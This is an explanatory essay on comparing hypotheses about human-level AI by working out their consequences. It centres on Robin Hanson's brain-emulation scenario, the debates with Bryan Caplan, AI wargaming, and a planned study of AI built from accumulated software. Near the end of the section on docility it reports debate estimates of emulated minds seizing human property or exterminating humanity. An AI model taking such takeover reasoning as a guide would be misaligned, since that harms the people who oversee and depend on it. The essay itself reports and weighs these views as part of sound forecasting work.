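# Comparing rival hypotheses about human-level AI by playing out their consequences

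## What is being compared, and how?

Human-level AI means artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well and at comparable or lower cost. Researchers who forecast AI disagree about when it will arrive and what it will be. Some expect engineers to copy human brains into computers. Others expect programmers to keep adding software tools until hardly any work remains that only people can do. Still others expect AI systems to take over AI research and speed up their own development. Each of these views is an AI hypothesis, a claim about how human-level AI would work or be built.

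Human-level AI does not exist yet, so direct evidence about it is scarce. One way to compare hypotheses about it is to suppose each true in turn, work out the economy and society that would follow, and set the results side by side. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worked out the consequences of brain emulation in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). An emulation, or "em", is a computer model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. In May 2015, while the book was in draft, Hanson proposed a second study, of AI as accumulated software, to compare with it. His proposal, which George Mason University filed as *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, briefly sets out the whole approach. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy funded it in 2016.

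### Hypotheses, dates and scenarios

An AI hypothesis describes a mechanism for human-level AI but doesn't say when it will arrive. Two people can both forecast 2045 with different mechanisms in mind. If one imagines copied lawyers and the other imagines a very good suite of legal software, they should expect quite different labour markets in 2046. A survey that asks only for dates pools their answers as if they meant the same thing.

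A scenario is a detailed account of what would happen if stated assumptions held. The claims inside it are conditional forecasts: they concern what happens if some condition holds, and they leave open how likely the condition is. Hanson put separate numbers on these separate questions. Anders Sandberg, a futures researcher who discussed the book alongside his essay *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, quotes the passage. Hanson gave his exact scenario much less than one chance in a thousand. Granting his key assumptions, he expected the analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30 percent of future situations, and with no condition attached, to at least 10 percent. (Hanson later quoted the unconditional figure as 5 percent, in his post *Why Age of Em Will Happen*.) If the analysis is worthless whenever the assumptions fail, the figures fit together as a product:

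P(useful) = P(useful | assumptions hold) × P(assumptions hold)

Taken at face value, 10 percent against 30 implies that Hanson gave his assumptions about a one-in-three chance of being true, and 5 percent against 30 implies one in six. In the same post he raised the unconditional figure to 80 percent, but the claim he spelled out there starts from the moment when ems cost no more than a median human worker, so it still assumes that ems arrive.

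Each detail added to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson told Andy Fitch he worried that vivid detail might persuade readers unfairly. He said in his defence that he almost never combines several uncertain details to reach a further conclusion, so a reader can reject most of them and still accept the rest of the book. That defence seems fair for minor details, but it doesn't cover the big assumptions, such as competitive markets under light regulation, on which much of the book depends.

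Positive analysis concerns what would happen, while normative analysis concerns what people should do about it. Hanson's basic method is to "focus first on expectations, rather than on hopes" (from his book, quoted on the economics site Econlib). He told Fitch that it wasn't his job to make readers like or dislike the em world. He did not keep entirely to this. Seth Baum (2017), in his review of the book, *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, pointed out that Hanson also proposes subsidies to speed the arrival of ems, and that his pages on prediction markets (betting markets used for forecasting) seem mostly to promote them for society today. An author's values can influence positive analysis through the choice of topics, even when each sentence only describes what would happen.

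### Four ways to divide the problem

Hanson's 2015 proposal opens with four ways to divide up what there is to learn about future AI. The second, about power, distinguishes unipolar scenarios, where one actor or tight coalition controls advanced AI, from multipolar ones, where many independent actors do. The table shows the four divisions and where his two studies fall.

| Division | Options | *The Age of Em* | The proposed software study |
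|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the story | Paths to AI, or consequences after it arrives | Mostly consequences | Both, with more on the transition |
| Control | Unipolar or multipolar | Multipolar | Multipolar |
| Type of AI | Emulated brains, accumulated software, or a breakthrough in mind design | Emulated brains | Accumulated software |
| Kind of analysis | Positive or normative | Mostly positive | Mostly positive |

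The options multiply out to 24 combinations, and Hanson claimed only that his next one would cover "a non-trivial fraction of interesting cases". He stayed with multipolar worlds partly because economists have good tools for them. He told Fitch that his simplifying assumptions were like looking for the keys under the lamppost, which he said is what theorists usually do. As a result, someone who expects one laboratory to make a breakthrough and dominate everyone else learns little from either study.

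The types of AI differ in lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. A breakthrough in mind design is very lumpy, while accumulated software is hardly lumpy at all. Emulation is lumpy because, Hanson argued, partial or near emulations have far less economic value than complete ones, so the economy gets little warning before complete ones arrive. Software, by contrast, is already useful below human level. He therefore found the transition to emulations especially hard to forecast and concentrated on the world after it, but he thought he might say much more about the transition to a software-based economy. The two studies are somewhat awkward to compare, since the first covers little of the transition period, where he expected the second to be strong.

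Lumpiness in invention is also distinct from the speed of diffusion, which is how fast a new technology spreads into everyday use across the economy. Even if a laboratory produced human-level AI in one jump, firms could take twenty years to reorganise around it.

### The method, step by step

1. Specify the mechanism: what the AI is, what it costs, and what it can and cannot do.
2. Hold other assumptions fixed, such as how competitive markets are and how much governments regulate.
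3. Derive the consequences with ordinary social science.
4. Repeat the exercise for a rival hypothesis.
5. Compare the same variables in both results.
6. Look for discriminating observations, meaning things that people could observe and that one AI hypothesis makes much more likely than another does.

The first three steps describe *The Age of Em*. Hanson assumes that emulations (ems) are cheap to make, repeatedly applies textbook results from many fields, and combines the answers into one self-consistent scenario. He uses the value of a parameter that looks clearly most likely, or the one that is simplest to analyse if none does. He also assumes that customs nobody can explain will continue. For example, he expects ems to swear because people do today, though nobody fully understands why. The proposal adds the rival hypothesis and a final comparison with the em analysis. That comparison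 is necessary because two well-made scenarios, however different, do not show which of them is coming.

Suppose a lawyer earns $100 an hour and an ordinary case takes ten hours, so the client pays $1,000. The dollar figures here and below are illustrative.

Under the copying hypothesis, a firm can scan one good lawyer and run as many copies as it likes, each needing $5 an hour of hardware and electricity (step 1). Markets stay competitive, no law limits copying, and clients want about as much legal work as before (step 2). Supply and demand then set the wage (step 3). As long as a copy earns more than $5 an hour, somebody gains by making another and charging slightly less, so the wage falls towards $5. Hanson estimates that once a thousand scanned people compete for jobs, with a thousand useful tweaks to their minds available, almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the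 cost of hardware and utilities, which here means at most $20 an hour, or $200 for the case. Most of the premium for skill also disappears, because a firm can train one copy and then duplicate the training.

Now the rival (step 4). Nobody can copy a lawyer, but software can search documents and write first drafts, and those tasks took up five of the ten hours. The software costs next to nothing to run, and the assumptions about markets and clients stay as they were. Each lawyer can handle twice as many cases. What happens to the wage then depends on how many more cases clients bring once cases get cheaper. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, ε, roughly the percentage by which purchases grow when the price falls by one percent. If the number of lawyers is fixed in the short run and ε is constant, the wage w depends on the human hours per case h as follows:

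w ∝ h^((1 − ε)/ε)

With ε = 2, halving the hours raises the lawyer's wage to about $141, and the case costs about $707. With ε = 0.5, the wage drops to $50 and the case costs $250. With ε = 1, the wage stays the same.

Comparing the same variables (step 5) shows that the case gets cheaper under both hypotheses, so its price is a poor guide to which of them is true. The wage is a better guide. Under copying, it ends up near the hardware cost whatever the elasticity, and demand determines only how many copies find work, whereas under task automation demand also determines whether the wage rises or falls. The hypotheses differ in timing too. Hanson calls emulation an all-or-nothing technology, which should displace most human workers over a short period, while software takes over tasks gradually.

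Step 6 is harder than it looks. Suppose pay for document review collapses while pay for trial lawyers climbs. This pattern is about equally likely under task automation and under copying, so the right multiplier for the odds is close to one. Hanson expects computers to go on taking tasks from people before ems appear, and assumes only that such software will be less than halfway to human-level abilities when they do. Someone who overlooked this might think the pattern six times as likely under task automation and wrongly multiply the odds by six. Software that did nearly all mental work while nobody could emulate a brain would be much better evidence for telling the hypotheses apart, because it contradicts the claim that emulations come first.

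The wage result also depends heavily on the assumptions in step 2. If governments allowed only ten copies of each lawyer, for example, the wage would stay well above the hardware cost. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could restrict copying, though he thinks it would need surveillance that is hard to manage. A reader who finds such coordination likely has reason to reject the wage result but can keep the hypothesis about how the AI works.

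### Desk studies and games with players

People call this sort of exercise "wargaming", a word that covers two activities. In desk analysis, a single author thinks through what each side would do and what would follow. In a wargame proper, people play actors with conflicting aims and an umpire decides what follows from their moves. In a tabletop exercise, which is looser and based on discussion, participants respond in role to a described situation. *The Age of Em* is desk analysis of one hypothesis. Baum noted that Hanson discussed variations on his main scenario only briefly, towards the end of the book.

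Games with players are older than scenario writing. In 1824 Georg von Reisswitz, a Prussian lieutenant, published rules for a *Kriegsspiel* in which officers moved pieces over a scale map, an umpire told each side only what it could plausibly know, and dice helped decide the outcome of combat. The Prussian army adopted it for training, and other armies followed later in the century. Scenario writing as a planning technique dates from the 1950s, when Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, wrote step-by-step accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and what might follow. Around 1970 Pierre Wack and his colleagues at the oil company Shell adapted the technique to business. They presented managers with a scenario in which the oil price rose sharply before the crisis of 1973 occurred.

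Planners in the Shell tradition usually write several scenarios, covering different ways the things they are most unsure about could turn out. Hanson complained that working out one baseline in depth "seems taboo among many professional futurists today"; Baum replied that the futurists he knew were open to a wide range of approaches. A recent example of the many-scenario style comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that names Shell's energy scenarios among its models. Its staff listed 25 factors that might shape advanced AI and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, which gave 512 combinations. They threw out those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. The published set, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, has five core scenarios organised by two variables: whether automated AI research drives rapid progress or progress levels off,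 and whether one actor dominates or several compete. The second variable is Hanson's unipolar–multipolar division.

The team called its scenarios "not predictive", and its choice of which to include supports that. It left out worlds where powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) cause no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. In a set chosen this way, the number of scenarios with a given outcome doesn't indicate how probable that outcome is.

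In March 2022, Ryan Blough's *Wargaming AGI Development* suggested using wargames to explore how AGI (artificial general intelligence, a near-synonym for human-level AI) might be developed. Blough had been reading debates between AI researchers on the forum LessWrong and noticed how often they asked one another for a concrete situation to argue about. Military games produce many such situations, some involving weapons that do not exist. He based his idea on a game for six student teams of about five people each, with Russia, China and North Korea on one side and Taiwan and two American commands on the other. Before the fighting, the teams had budgets of $200 billion to spend on a list of about 75 items. No team wanted another aircraft carrier, and the Americans spent a huge part of their money on quantum computing and gained nothing from it.

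Blough would have kept the shopping and the diplomacy and cut most of the combat. In his version, the designers would set the number and funding of AI organisations, the supply of researchers, the quality of government regulation and the degree of secrecy. They would also need a number for alignment, roughly how far researchers, organisations and governments work toward the same goals, but Blough had no military example to borrow for this. He proposed choosing what to include by asking people who had thought hard about the subject for the six to eight dimensions that matter most.

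Some of the military games he drew on are well suited to comparing hypotheses, because the designers have one group play with current capabilities and another with new ones, then compare the results. An AI game could likewise give identical teams the same budgets but different rulebooks, one in which firms can copy workers and another in which they can automate only single tasks. However, the rules would assume the hypothesis, so the players could not test it. They could only show how people behave if it is true.

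When a reader objected that an AI game would be far more speculative than a military one, Blough agreed and added that it would have no predictive power at that stage. People who run such games still argue over this point. Blough expected the game to give players a shared set of events to argue about, and to let several factors interact at once, where written debates tend to take them one at a time. Another reader pointed him to Shahar Avin, a Cambridge researcher who had already been running games of roughly this kind. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) later drew on 43 sessions of one such game, *Intelligence Rising*, held over four years.

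### Why write a book about an unlikely future?

Hanson gave his reason to the journalist John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. If the future is important enough for a hundred books of scenarios, then every scenario with at least a one percent chance deserves a book. A hundred books would be enough, since at most a hundred mutually exclusive scenarios can each have that chance. He wanted betting markets to estimate how likely disruptive technologies are and when they would arrive, leaving authors free to work out the consequences. He also argued that emulation was neglected, because by his estimate perhaps a hundred times as many people worked on standard AI, and he doubted that standard AI was a hundred times as likely. The first people to study a scenario also get the easy results.

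Sandberg shared this intuition and tested it with a small model. A researcher divides one unit of effort, in shares a₁ to a_N, among N scenarios with probabilities P₁ to P_N. When scenario j comes true, the payoff is √a_j, so extra effort on any one scenario adds less and less. If the researcher knows the probabilities, the best shares are proportional to their squares, so a scenario twice as likely as another should get four times the work, which is the reverse of what Hanson wanted. If the probability estimates are pure noise, an even split is best. The choice of split makes only a modest difference. With two scenarios and known probabilities, an even split scores about 0.71 on average and the better strategies reach about 0.8. Sandberg still sided with Hanson, because the number of possible futures is very large and extra effort at forecasting them has strongly diminishing returns.

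Others doubt that the exercise is worth the effort. Sandberg mentions Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of technology, who thinks it wastes intellectual resources to start from an outrageous assumption and work out the conclusions. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns policymakers against anchoring on specific scenarios and overlooking the assumptions embedded in them. A long book about a single future encourages that mistake, and a second book that covers the same variables under a different hypothesis is a fairly good protection against it.

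The one-percent rule depends on someone deciding what counts as one scenario, which is a bigger weakness than either objection identifies. If we divide accumulated software into two hundred varieties, most of them fall below the threshold, even though together they pass easily. By Hanson's own figures, the exact world of *The Age of Em* has a probability under one in a thousand, too low to qualify for a book, while the wide range of similar worlds around it qualifies at 5 or 10 percent.

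## What follows if human-level AI is copied from human brains?

Engineers who could copy a working brain into a computer would have human-level AI without understanding how intelligence works. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) set out most of what Hanson thought would follow ("upload" is an older word for an em). *The Age of Em* is the long version, and Hanson was still giving a talk under that title at a Foresight Institute event in 2026. In his chain of inferences, the economic ones are fairly strong if the assumptions hold, but the later ones about politics, religion and romance are weaker.

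### Copying without understanding

Programmers who want old software to run on a new machine can rewrite it, or they can write an emulator, a program that makes the new machine behave like the old one. To write an emulator, they need to understand the old machine but not its software. Hanson wants to do the same for the brain, which he says would take three technologies: lots of cheap, fast parallel computers; scans of a particular brain, detailed enough to show each cell's type and connections; and models of how each type of cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. None is good enough yet, but he guesses that all three might be within roughly a century.

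If computers are the last of the three technologies to arrive, Hanson expects a broad transition that people see coming. If scanning is last, he expects a narrow transition that people still see coming. If cell models are last, he expects a narrow one that takes people by surprise.

Hanson starts his main analysis when ems are already cheap, and he simplifies heavily. He assumes that markets are competitive, regulation is light, and other kinds of AI remain too weak to replace ems. Running an em costs an amount proportional to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. He also assumes that ems are opaque, meaning that nobody understands the large-scale organisation of a brain, so nobody can usefully reorganise one beyond a limited set of tweaks or merge two copies into one mind. In 1994 he wrote that the upload era would end once people could do these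 things, and that the world after it seemed particularly hard to project. The opacity assumption is therefore partly a forecast about neuroscience and partly a limit on what he thinks he can analyse.

### Why wages fall

If firms can copy a lawyer freely, the lawyer's wage falls towards the cost of the hardware that runs each copy. But a lawyer has to agree to be copied first, and few people today would agree to live at subsistence.

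In 1994, Hanson imagined a contract lawyer who is already an upload and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would start without the original's job, spouse or possessions. She might agree if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the price of its own brain and body and pay off the loan. So she keeps agreeing to new copies until the wage falls to her minimum. Even if other lawyers refuse to be copied, a few uploads who reason like her will bring the wage down to roughly the lowest that any one of them accepts, and a large share of all contract lawyers will then be copies of that one person.

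The argument therefore requires only that a few capable people accept a hard life, that they form no cartel, and that no law stops them. Hanson adds that values would shift, because a copy inherits its original's values almost perfectly. Investors would look for able people with extreme and pliable values, since such people are most likely to repay a loan. Uploads who copied themselves just for pleasure would multiply for a while, then lose out to those who invested better. He expects the survivors to give up luxuries that don't make them more productive, though not to become as poor as possible.

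An em living at subsistence has to pay for hardware, energy, cooling, space and communication lines, but in virtual reality it need not feel hunger, cold or illness. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson expects most ems to barely afford to exist while working half or more of their waking hours. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he says employers today hire fewer lawyers than janitors because lawyers cost more. Em employers would not have to pay a premium for skill, so he expects them to hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

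### A thousand people, many times over

The same competition determines which people the ems are copied from. Suppose, for illustration, that two ems each need $5 an hour of hardware and one gets 10 percent more done. If prices fall until the better worker only just covers her hardware, the other earns about $4.55 an hour and can't pay for his. Today the second-best lawyer finds work because the best one has only so many hours, a limit that copying removes.

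Hanson concludes that most wages would go to copies of the thousand most productive people. He calls the copies of one person a clan. He expects clan members to trust one another more than identical twins do, and clans to take over much of finance, legal liability and politics as a result. The figure of a thousand is uncertain. In 1994 he thought the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all the niches, and in MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* he spoke of the best few hundred humans. The number depends on how much jobs differ and how much variety is worth. A large clan may do badly in trades that need fresh ideas but well in trades like contract law, where one copy's good record helps the reputation of the rest.

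Early uploads may also have an advantage over later ones. If scanning a new brain costs far more than copying an existing upload, latecomers will struggle to compete with those who already have long experience and a proven record. Hanson argued in the 1994 article that delay makes this worse, because computers keep getting cheaper, which lets the first uploads run faster and copy themselves more cheaply. His argument implies that people worried about inequality should want the technology sooner. He gave little weight to what governments might do during a delay.

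Hanson compares the people whose brains are copied to Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. He also expects their copies, called ems, to value hard work, religion and conformity, because ems would be poor and poor nations today value these things more than rich nations do. But an em would have a billionaire's talents and a subsistence farmer's income, so comparisons with talented people and with poor people can give opposite answers, and it is hard to say which to trust.

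### Speed, cities and one-hour lives

The cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, so an hour of its thinking costs the same at any speed. An em running at a thousand times human speed needs a thousand times as much hardware, but it does a thousand hours of thinking in each hour of clock time. Ems therefore choose their speeds for reasons other than cost.

Hanson expects the economy of ems, or emulated human brains, to double about every month, so jobs change quickly in calendar time. But an em running at a thousand times human speed, which he takes as typical, completes a hundred-year career in 37 days, about the time the economy takes to double. Hanson says that ems at this speed don't need to retrain much. Slower ems see their jobs change before their careers end.

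Speed also explains the cities. If a human reacts in a tenth of a second, an em at a thousand times human speed reacts in a ten-thousandth, and in that time light travels 30 kilometres, or 15 there and back. Hanson gives 15 kilometres as the limit within which such ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality. So they crowd into a few tall, hot cities, with about half the volume given over to cooling pipes. Long trips become absurd. Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, notes that an hour's flight from New York to Los Angeles would last such an em some forty subjective days. (Alexander is a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex.)

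Social classes also come from differences in speed. Managers run fast so that they can coordinate more people. Ems cluster at speeds about eight times apart. Faster groups have higher status, and each group has its own culture. One vote per em works badly when some voters experience a thousand times as much time as others, so Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed.

Short-lived copies do most of the work. An em starts its day by splitting off a "spur", which works on a task for perhaps an hour and then ends or retires to a much slower speed. Hanson reckons that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, though the em loses whatever the spur learned. Part of the saving comes from avoiding tiredness. Hanson, in a passage that Alexander quotes, cites research in which mental performance falls by about 0.1 percent per minute of work and recovers at 1 percent per minute of rest. Alexander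 imagines a surgeon who gets one good night's sleep and whose employer then starts every shift with a fresh copy of that rested mind, so the sleep is paid for only once.

This only works if the spur accepts being deleted. In 1994 Hanson compared deletion to forgetting a party because you were too drunk, and he expects people who see it as death to lose work to people who don't. Again, a few people with the right attitude are enough. But each spur has to keep that attitude until the end of the hour, when it faces deletion and another copy carries on.

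### How an economy could double in weeks

The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. It doesn't grow faster partly because factories can make machines quickly but can't make workers, and extra machines add less and less output without more people to use them. In the em economy, a factory that makes computers also makes workers, who arrive fully trained. Output can then grow about as fast as factories can reproduce their own equipment.

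Hanson estimates that speed by asking how long today's machine shops and factories take to produce machines similar in quality, quantity, variety and value to their own. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he answers one to three months. He also cites designs, two to three decades old, for systems that might reproduce themselves almost completely in six to twelve months. He concludes that present manufacturing could copy itself in a few weeks to a few months, and that further innovation would shorten this time.

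The step to a doubling time is short. Suppose machines worth K make new machines worth K every T months, and owners reinvest everything:

dK/dt = K/T, so the doubling time is T × ln 2, or about 0.69 T

One to three months then gives a doubling time of three to nine weeks, and six to twelve months gives about four to eight months. If owners reinvest only half of the output, all these doubling times become twice as long. Hanson relies on the faster figures, but the slower ones seem closer to what he needs, since an economy has to reproduce its mines, power supply and chip plants as well as its machine tools.

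Hanson's second estimate comes from history. By his figures, the forager economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 1,000, and the industrial economy every 15. Growth became 250 times faster with farming and then about 67 times faster with industry. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks. Hanson calls the predictions "fantastic" and admits that they rest on only a few data points. The two estimates agree, which is mildly encouraging, but both ranges are wide.

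Humans can't earn wages in this economy, but anyone who owns a share of it gets rich very quickly. In both works, Hanson advises people to hold assets and not depend on wages. People with no assets would need help, and in 1994 he suggested that politicians tax uploads and copying rather than ban them. The era lasts only one or two calendar years, and he declines to predict much after that.

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague in economics at George Mason, wrote a series of posts against the book in 2016, arguing that the world economy will never double in a year, let alone in a month. He thinks zoning rules alone could prevent it, as could shortages of natural resources or good locations. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson pointed out that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and to industry. He thinks obstacles can delay the start, but a city or nation that removed them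 might quickly dominate the world, which gives it a strong reason to do so. Caplan answered that growth on this scale meets an accelerating series of bottlenecks, and he called odds of one in a million "generous" for monthly doubling, even if ems do arrive. Under one of Caplan's posts, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has debated Hanson at length, asked which part of the infrastructure no amount of technology could double in a year.

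One in a million looks much too confident for a world that nobody has seen, especially as growth has jumped twice before. But Hanson's reply shows only that fast growth is possible, and his estimate of weeks depends on every important input keeping up. If power stations took a year to build, machine shops that could copy themselves in a month wouldn't help much.

### Retiring on ten dollars

Proportional cost has one more consequence, and Alexander gives the neatest example. Running an em at human speed costs $100 a year. A worker has saved only $10, which would pay for about five weeks. But at one-thousandth of human speed the cost is $0.10 a year, and $10 at 1 percent interest earns exactly $0.10. The em can live on the interest indefinitely. In general, with savings W, interest rate r and a full-speed cost of C, the speed it can afford is:

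s = rW / C = (0.01 × $10) / $100 = 1/1000

Alternatively, copies can pool their money. If a thousand copies save $10 each and all but one end at retirement, the randomly chosen survivor has $10,000. That earns $100 a year, which is enough to pay for running at full speed.

The slow retiree experiences one week in about nineteen years. That fits badly with an era that lasts two years at most, in which the retiree would experience less than eighteen hours. Hanson does say that a slow retiree's life expectancy depends mainly on how stable em civilisation is. A 1 percent return is also strangely low in an economy that doubles every month. If savings grew as fast as the economy, $10 would bring in about $83 a year and the em could retire at 83 percent of full speed. The example also depends on cost falling proportionally with speed, even at very low speeds. If storing the em's mind alone cost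 $0.20 a year, $10 at 1 percent wouldn't pay for retirement at any speed.

### Would employers copy the most docile people?

Caplan's other main objection is that humans would choose docile people to copy and enslave the copies (Caplan 2016). He argues that most people won't see ems as human, so the law won't protect them. At the start, humans will choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in, and they will choose out of self-interest, with slavery as an option. Slave owners have one selfish reason for restraint, which is that they don't know how much a slave can do. An owner of ems can find out by running a few dozen copies under threat of death, then hold every other copy to that standard with the threat of horrible pain. He thinks human control will last because owners will select ems for docility, as farmers do when they breed animals. Caplan claims this for a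 large majority of ems, not all. He also doubts that ems would be conscious, so he regards this as a great outcome, in which humans are rich and nobody suffers.

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that most people in history haven't been slaves, even where competition was strong, and that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical work. He thought the best comparison for ems was the few hundred most productive people alive, who aren't motivated by torture. Caplan answered that studies of motivation look at workers who are free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who weren't, built the bomb quickly. This example supports the claim that coercion can work, but it is weak evidence that ems would be docile, since nobody picked those scientists for their lack of personality.

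Hanson also replies, in *Caplan Debate Status*, that the first scans would destroy the original brain, so the first ems are either volunteers who expect decent treatment or victims of murder. This works well for the first copies but less well for later ones, whose treatment depends on who holds the file. He also says that low wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves. An owner gains the difference between a free em's wage and a slave's upkeep, which is zero if a free em earns only the $5 an hour that its hardware costs. But Hanson allows for wages of up to about four times the hardware cost, and at $20 an hour the owner would still gain $15 an hour.

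Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, questioned whether owners would know as much as Caplan thinks. An owner who checks once a day on ems running at a thousand times human speed leaves them unsupervised for almost three of their years, like the crew of a sailing ship on the longest voyages. Slavery has hardly worked well under such conditions. Caplan's argument would be stronger if other ems did the supervising, but then some ems would have to be less docile.

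The historical evidence Hanson offers is thin. He read up on the economics of slavery during the dispute, and in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) objected that some of the resulting statements were wrong and others open to challenge. Hanson's earlier writing also gives Caplan some support. In Hanson's 1994 article, investors look for "pliable" people, and pirates who steal a copy torture millions of duplicates into working as slaves, which would be pointless if torture were never profitable. Hanson also warns there that treating uploads as property might be especially unwise, because segregated groups are the ones that rebel.

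Hanson and Caplan end up disagreeing about how much ems would differ from people today. Hanson accepts that ems may be somewhat more submissive and hard-working, but notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850 and were still recognisably human. Caplan expects selection to push these traits much further. Which of them is right depends on how many em jobs need initiative. In jobs that do, an owner who selected for docility would probably lose some of the talent that made the person worth copying.

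The docility of ems matters to humans as well. Caplan argues that robot-like ems would leave humans in charge, but human-like ems would be dangerous. He says that even if each em generation has only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, so many generations pass in a calendar year that the yearly risk is around 40 percent. A risk that high requires about a hundred generations a year. Ems running at a thousand times human speed would go through forty generations of 25 years, which gives a yearly risk of 18 percent, still an alarming figure. Hanson replied that he could offer reasonable hope but no guarantee. After the two debated in New York in October 2016, Caplan reported that Hanson had put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year at 30 percent. Hanson commented that he had meant to say at most 30.

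### Where does the competition stop?

Alexander disputes the assumption that em minds would stay opaque. Hanson allows for small tweaks to them, including ones that suppress sexual desire. Alexander points out that a high enough dose of an ordinary antidepressant can already do that. He expects em brain science to advance very quickly, because researchers could test each change on thousands of copies and restore any that went wrong. An employer could apply the effect of a stimulant only to the parts of the brain where it helps. Whoever controls the software could also control the em's reward centre, which Alexander considers more abject than slavery. He thinks ems would end up as parts in an "Ascended Economy", his name for a future he takes from the philosopher Nick Land, in which companies trade with one another and grow without serving any human purpose.

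In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that Alexander underrates what human minds are good for. He argues that breaks raise productivity even in motivated workers, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities, and that people who only do the task in front of them often lose out to people who build relationships. Alexander has a demanding full-time job and writes long essays on the side, and Hanson says he is exactly the kind of person an em economy would want to copy, pretty much as he is. Hanson can't see thoughtless workers being the most productive in the early em era, but he offers no assurances about the long term.

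This is a fair answer to the crudest version of the worry, and it shows that an em with no inner life would probably be a bad manager. But an employer doesn't have to remove daydreaming altogether. A reader of Hanson's reply noted that an em who does the same work with 10 percent less processing power could take over a whole industry. The thousand clans arose from the same kind of competition, which favors useful edits as much as talent. Hanson saw the danger in 1994, when he wrote that if drug-like modification or even torture proved effective at changing values, "someone somewhere would likely use them". He hoped that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary. So his scenario stays human only while useful edits are hard to find, in an economy that pays very well for finding them. The era may be short by the calendar, but researchers running at a thousand times human speed would do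 a thousand years of work in each year of it, so edits could still go far.

### Dropping one assumption at a time

Hanson and Caplan once tried to measure how much depends on a single premise. Caplan had said that if employers copy robot-like people and treat them as slaves, at least 90 percent of the details in *The Age of Em* are wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and Caplan then lowered the figure to 80 percent. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four of the 23 verdicts and counted 12 disagreements in the remaining 19, or 63 percent. By his count, six of the 12 came from one premise about personality, that ems are like robots. Without those six, the disagreement rate would be about 31 percent. The sample is tiny, Caplan drew it from only half of the book's parts, and Hanson disputes the 12 objections.

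The table extends the exercise to the other assumptions. The judgements follow from the arguments above; Hanson gives no such list.

| Assumption dropped | What falls | What mostly survives |
|---|---|---|
| Some able ems accept subsistence pay, and no law or cartel stops them | Wages near hardware cost, a vast em population | Effects of speed, cheap training |
| Ems are free workers | Em wealth, politics and family life | Cheap labour, fast growth, dense cities |
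| Nobody can usefully edit a mind | Human-like culture, perhaps the clans | Cheap labour, fast growth |
| Cost is proportional to speed | Slow retirement, the wide range of speeds | Low wages, clans |
| Factories can reproduce their equipment in weeks | Monthly doubling, the very short era | Low wages, clans, spurs |
| Other AI stays far below human level | Demand for ems, and so nearly everything | Very little |

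The prediction of low wages holds under more of these changes than any other. If owners enslave their ems, competition between owners still pushes the price of em work towards the cost of hardware, and any free em has to match that price. The detailed predictions about em society fail most easily, because they assume that ems are both free and unedited.

Some of the assumptions also affect one another. If the economy doubled every ten years instead of every month, ems running at human speed could have whole careers without much retraining, which would remove one of the main reasons to expect ems to typically run a thousand times faster. Cities could then spread out, since slower ems tolerate longer delays. Humans who own shares would still get richer, but over decades.

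Unlike the others, the last row concerns a rival technology. An em has a whole human mind, including its need for rest, company and a reason to go on, and somebody has to pay for the hardware to run all of it. If ordinary software can draft the contract for less than that hardware costs, the em can't earn even a subsistence wage, however willing or talented it is.

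## What follows if human-level AI is built up from many software tools?

Hanson planned a second study in which ordinary software improves tool by tool until it reaches human level. He would assume that new tools cost and earn about as much as software has so far, and that no single actor dominates making or selling them.

### The planned study

Hanson first sent the proposal to the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks from powerful technologies. He wrote that nobody had paid for his work on ems, and that without funding he would probably turn to something else. In June 2016 Open Philanthropy awarded him $264,525 over three years, which George Mason University had budgeted for a quarter of his time in the academic year, half of his summers and an assistant. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy added $12,910 for the rising cost of releasing him from teaching, which brought the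 total to $277,435.

According to *George Mason University*, Open Philanthropy's page on the grant, the funder didn't think this was necessarily the most likely way for AI to develop. It hoped for useful data and an example for others to follow in analysing other scenarios. Its main worry was that the scenario might turn out to be very unlikely for foreseeable reasons, such as advanced AI being very different from other software. It took the risk because it wanted many scenarios analysed.

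Hanson planned to spend the first year collecting existing models of software costs and programmer productivity. Such models relate cost to the range of tasks a program handles, how many similar programs already exist, and how much the program's environment varies. In the second year, he would describe near-human-level AI in the same terms and apply the models, especially to the job of writing such software. In the third, he would publish the results, perhaps as a book, and compare them with the em scenario. He expected most of the insight to come from quick qualitative reasoning across many topics, as it had with ems, because formal models are slow and narrow.

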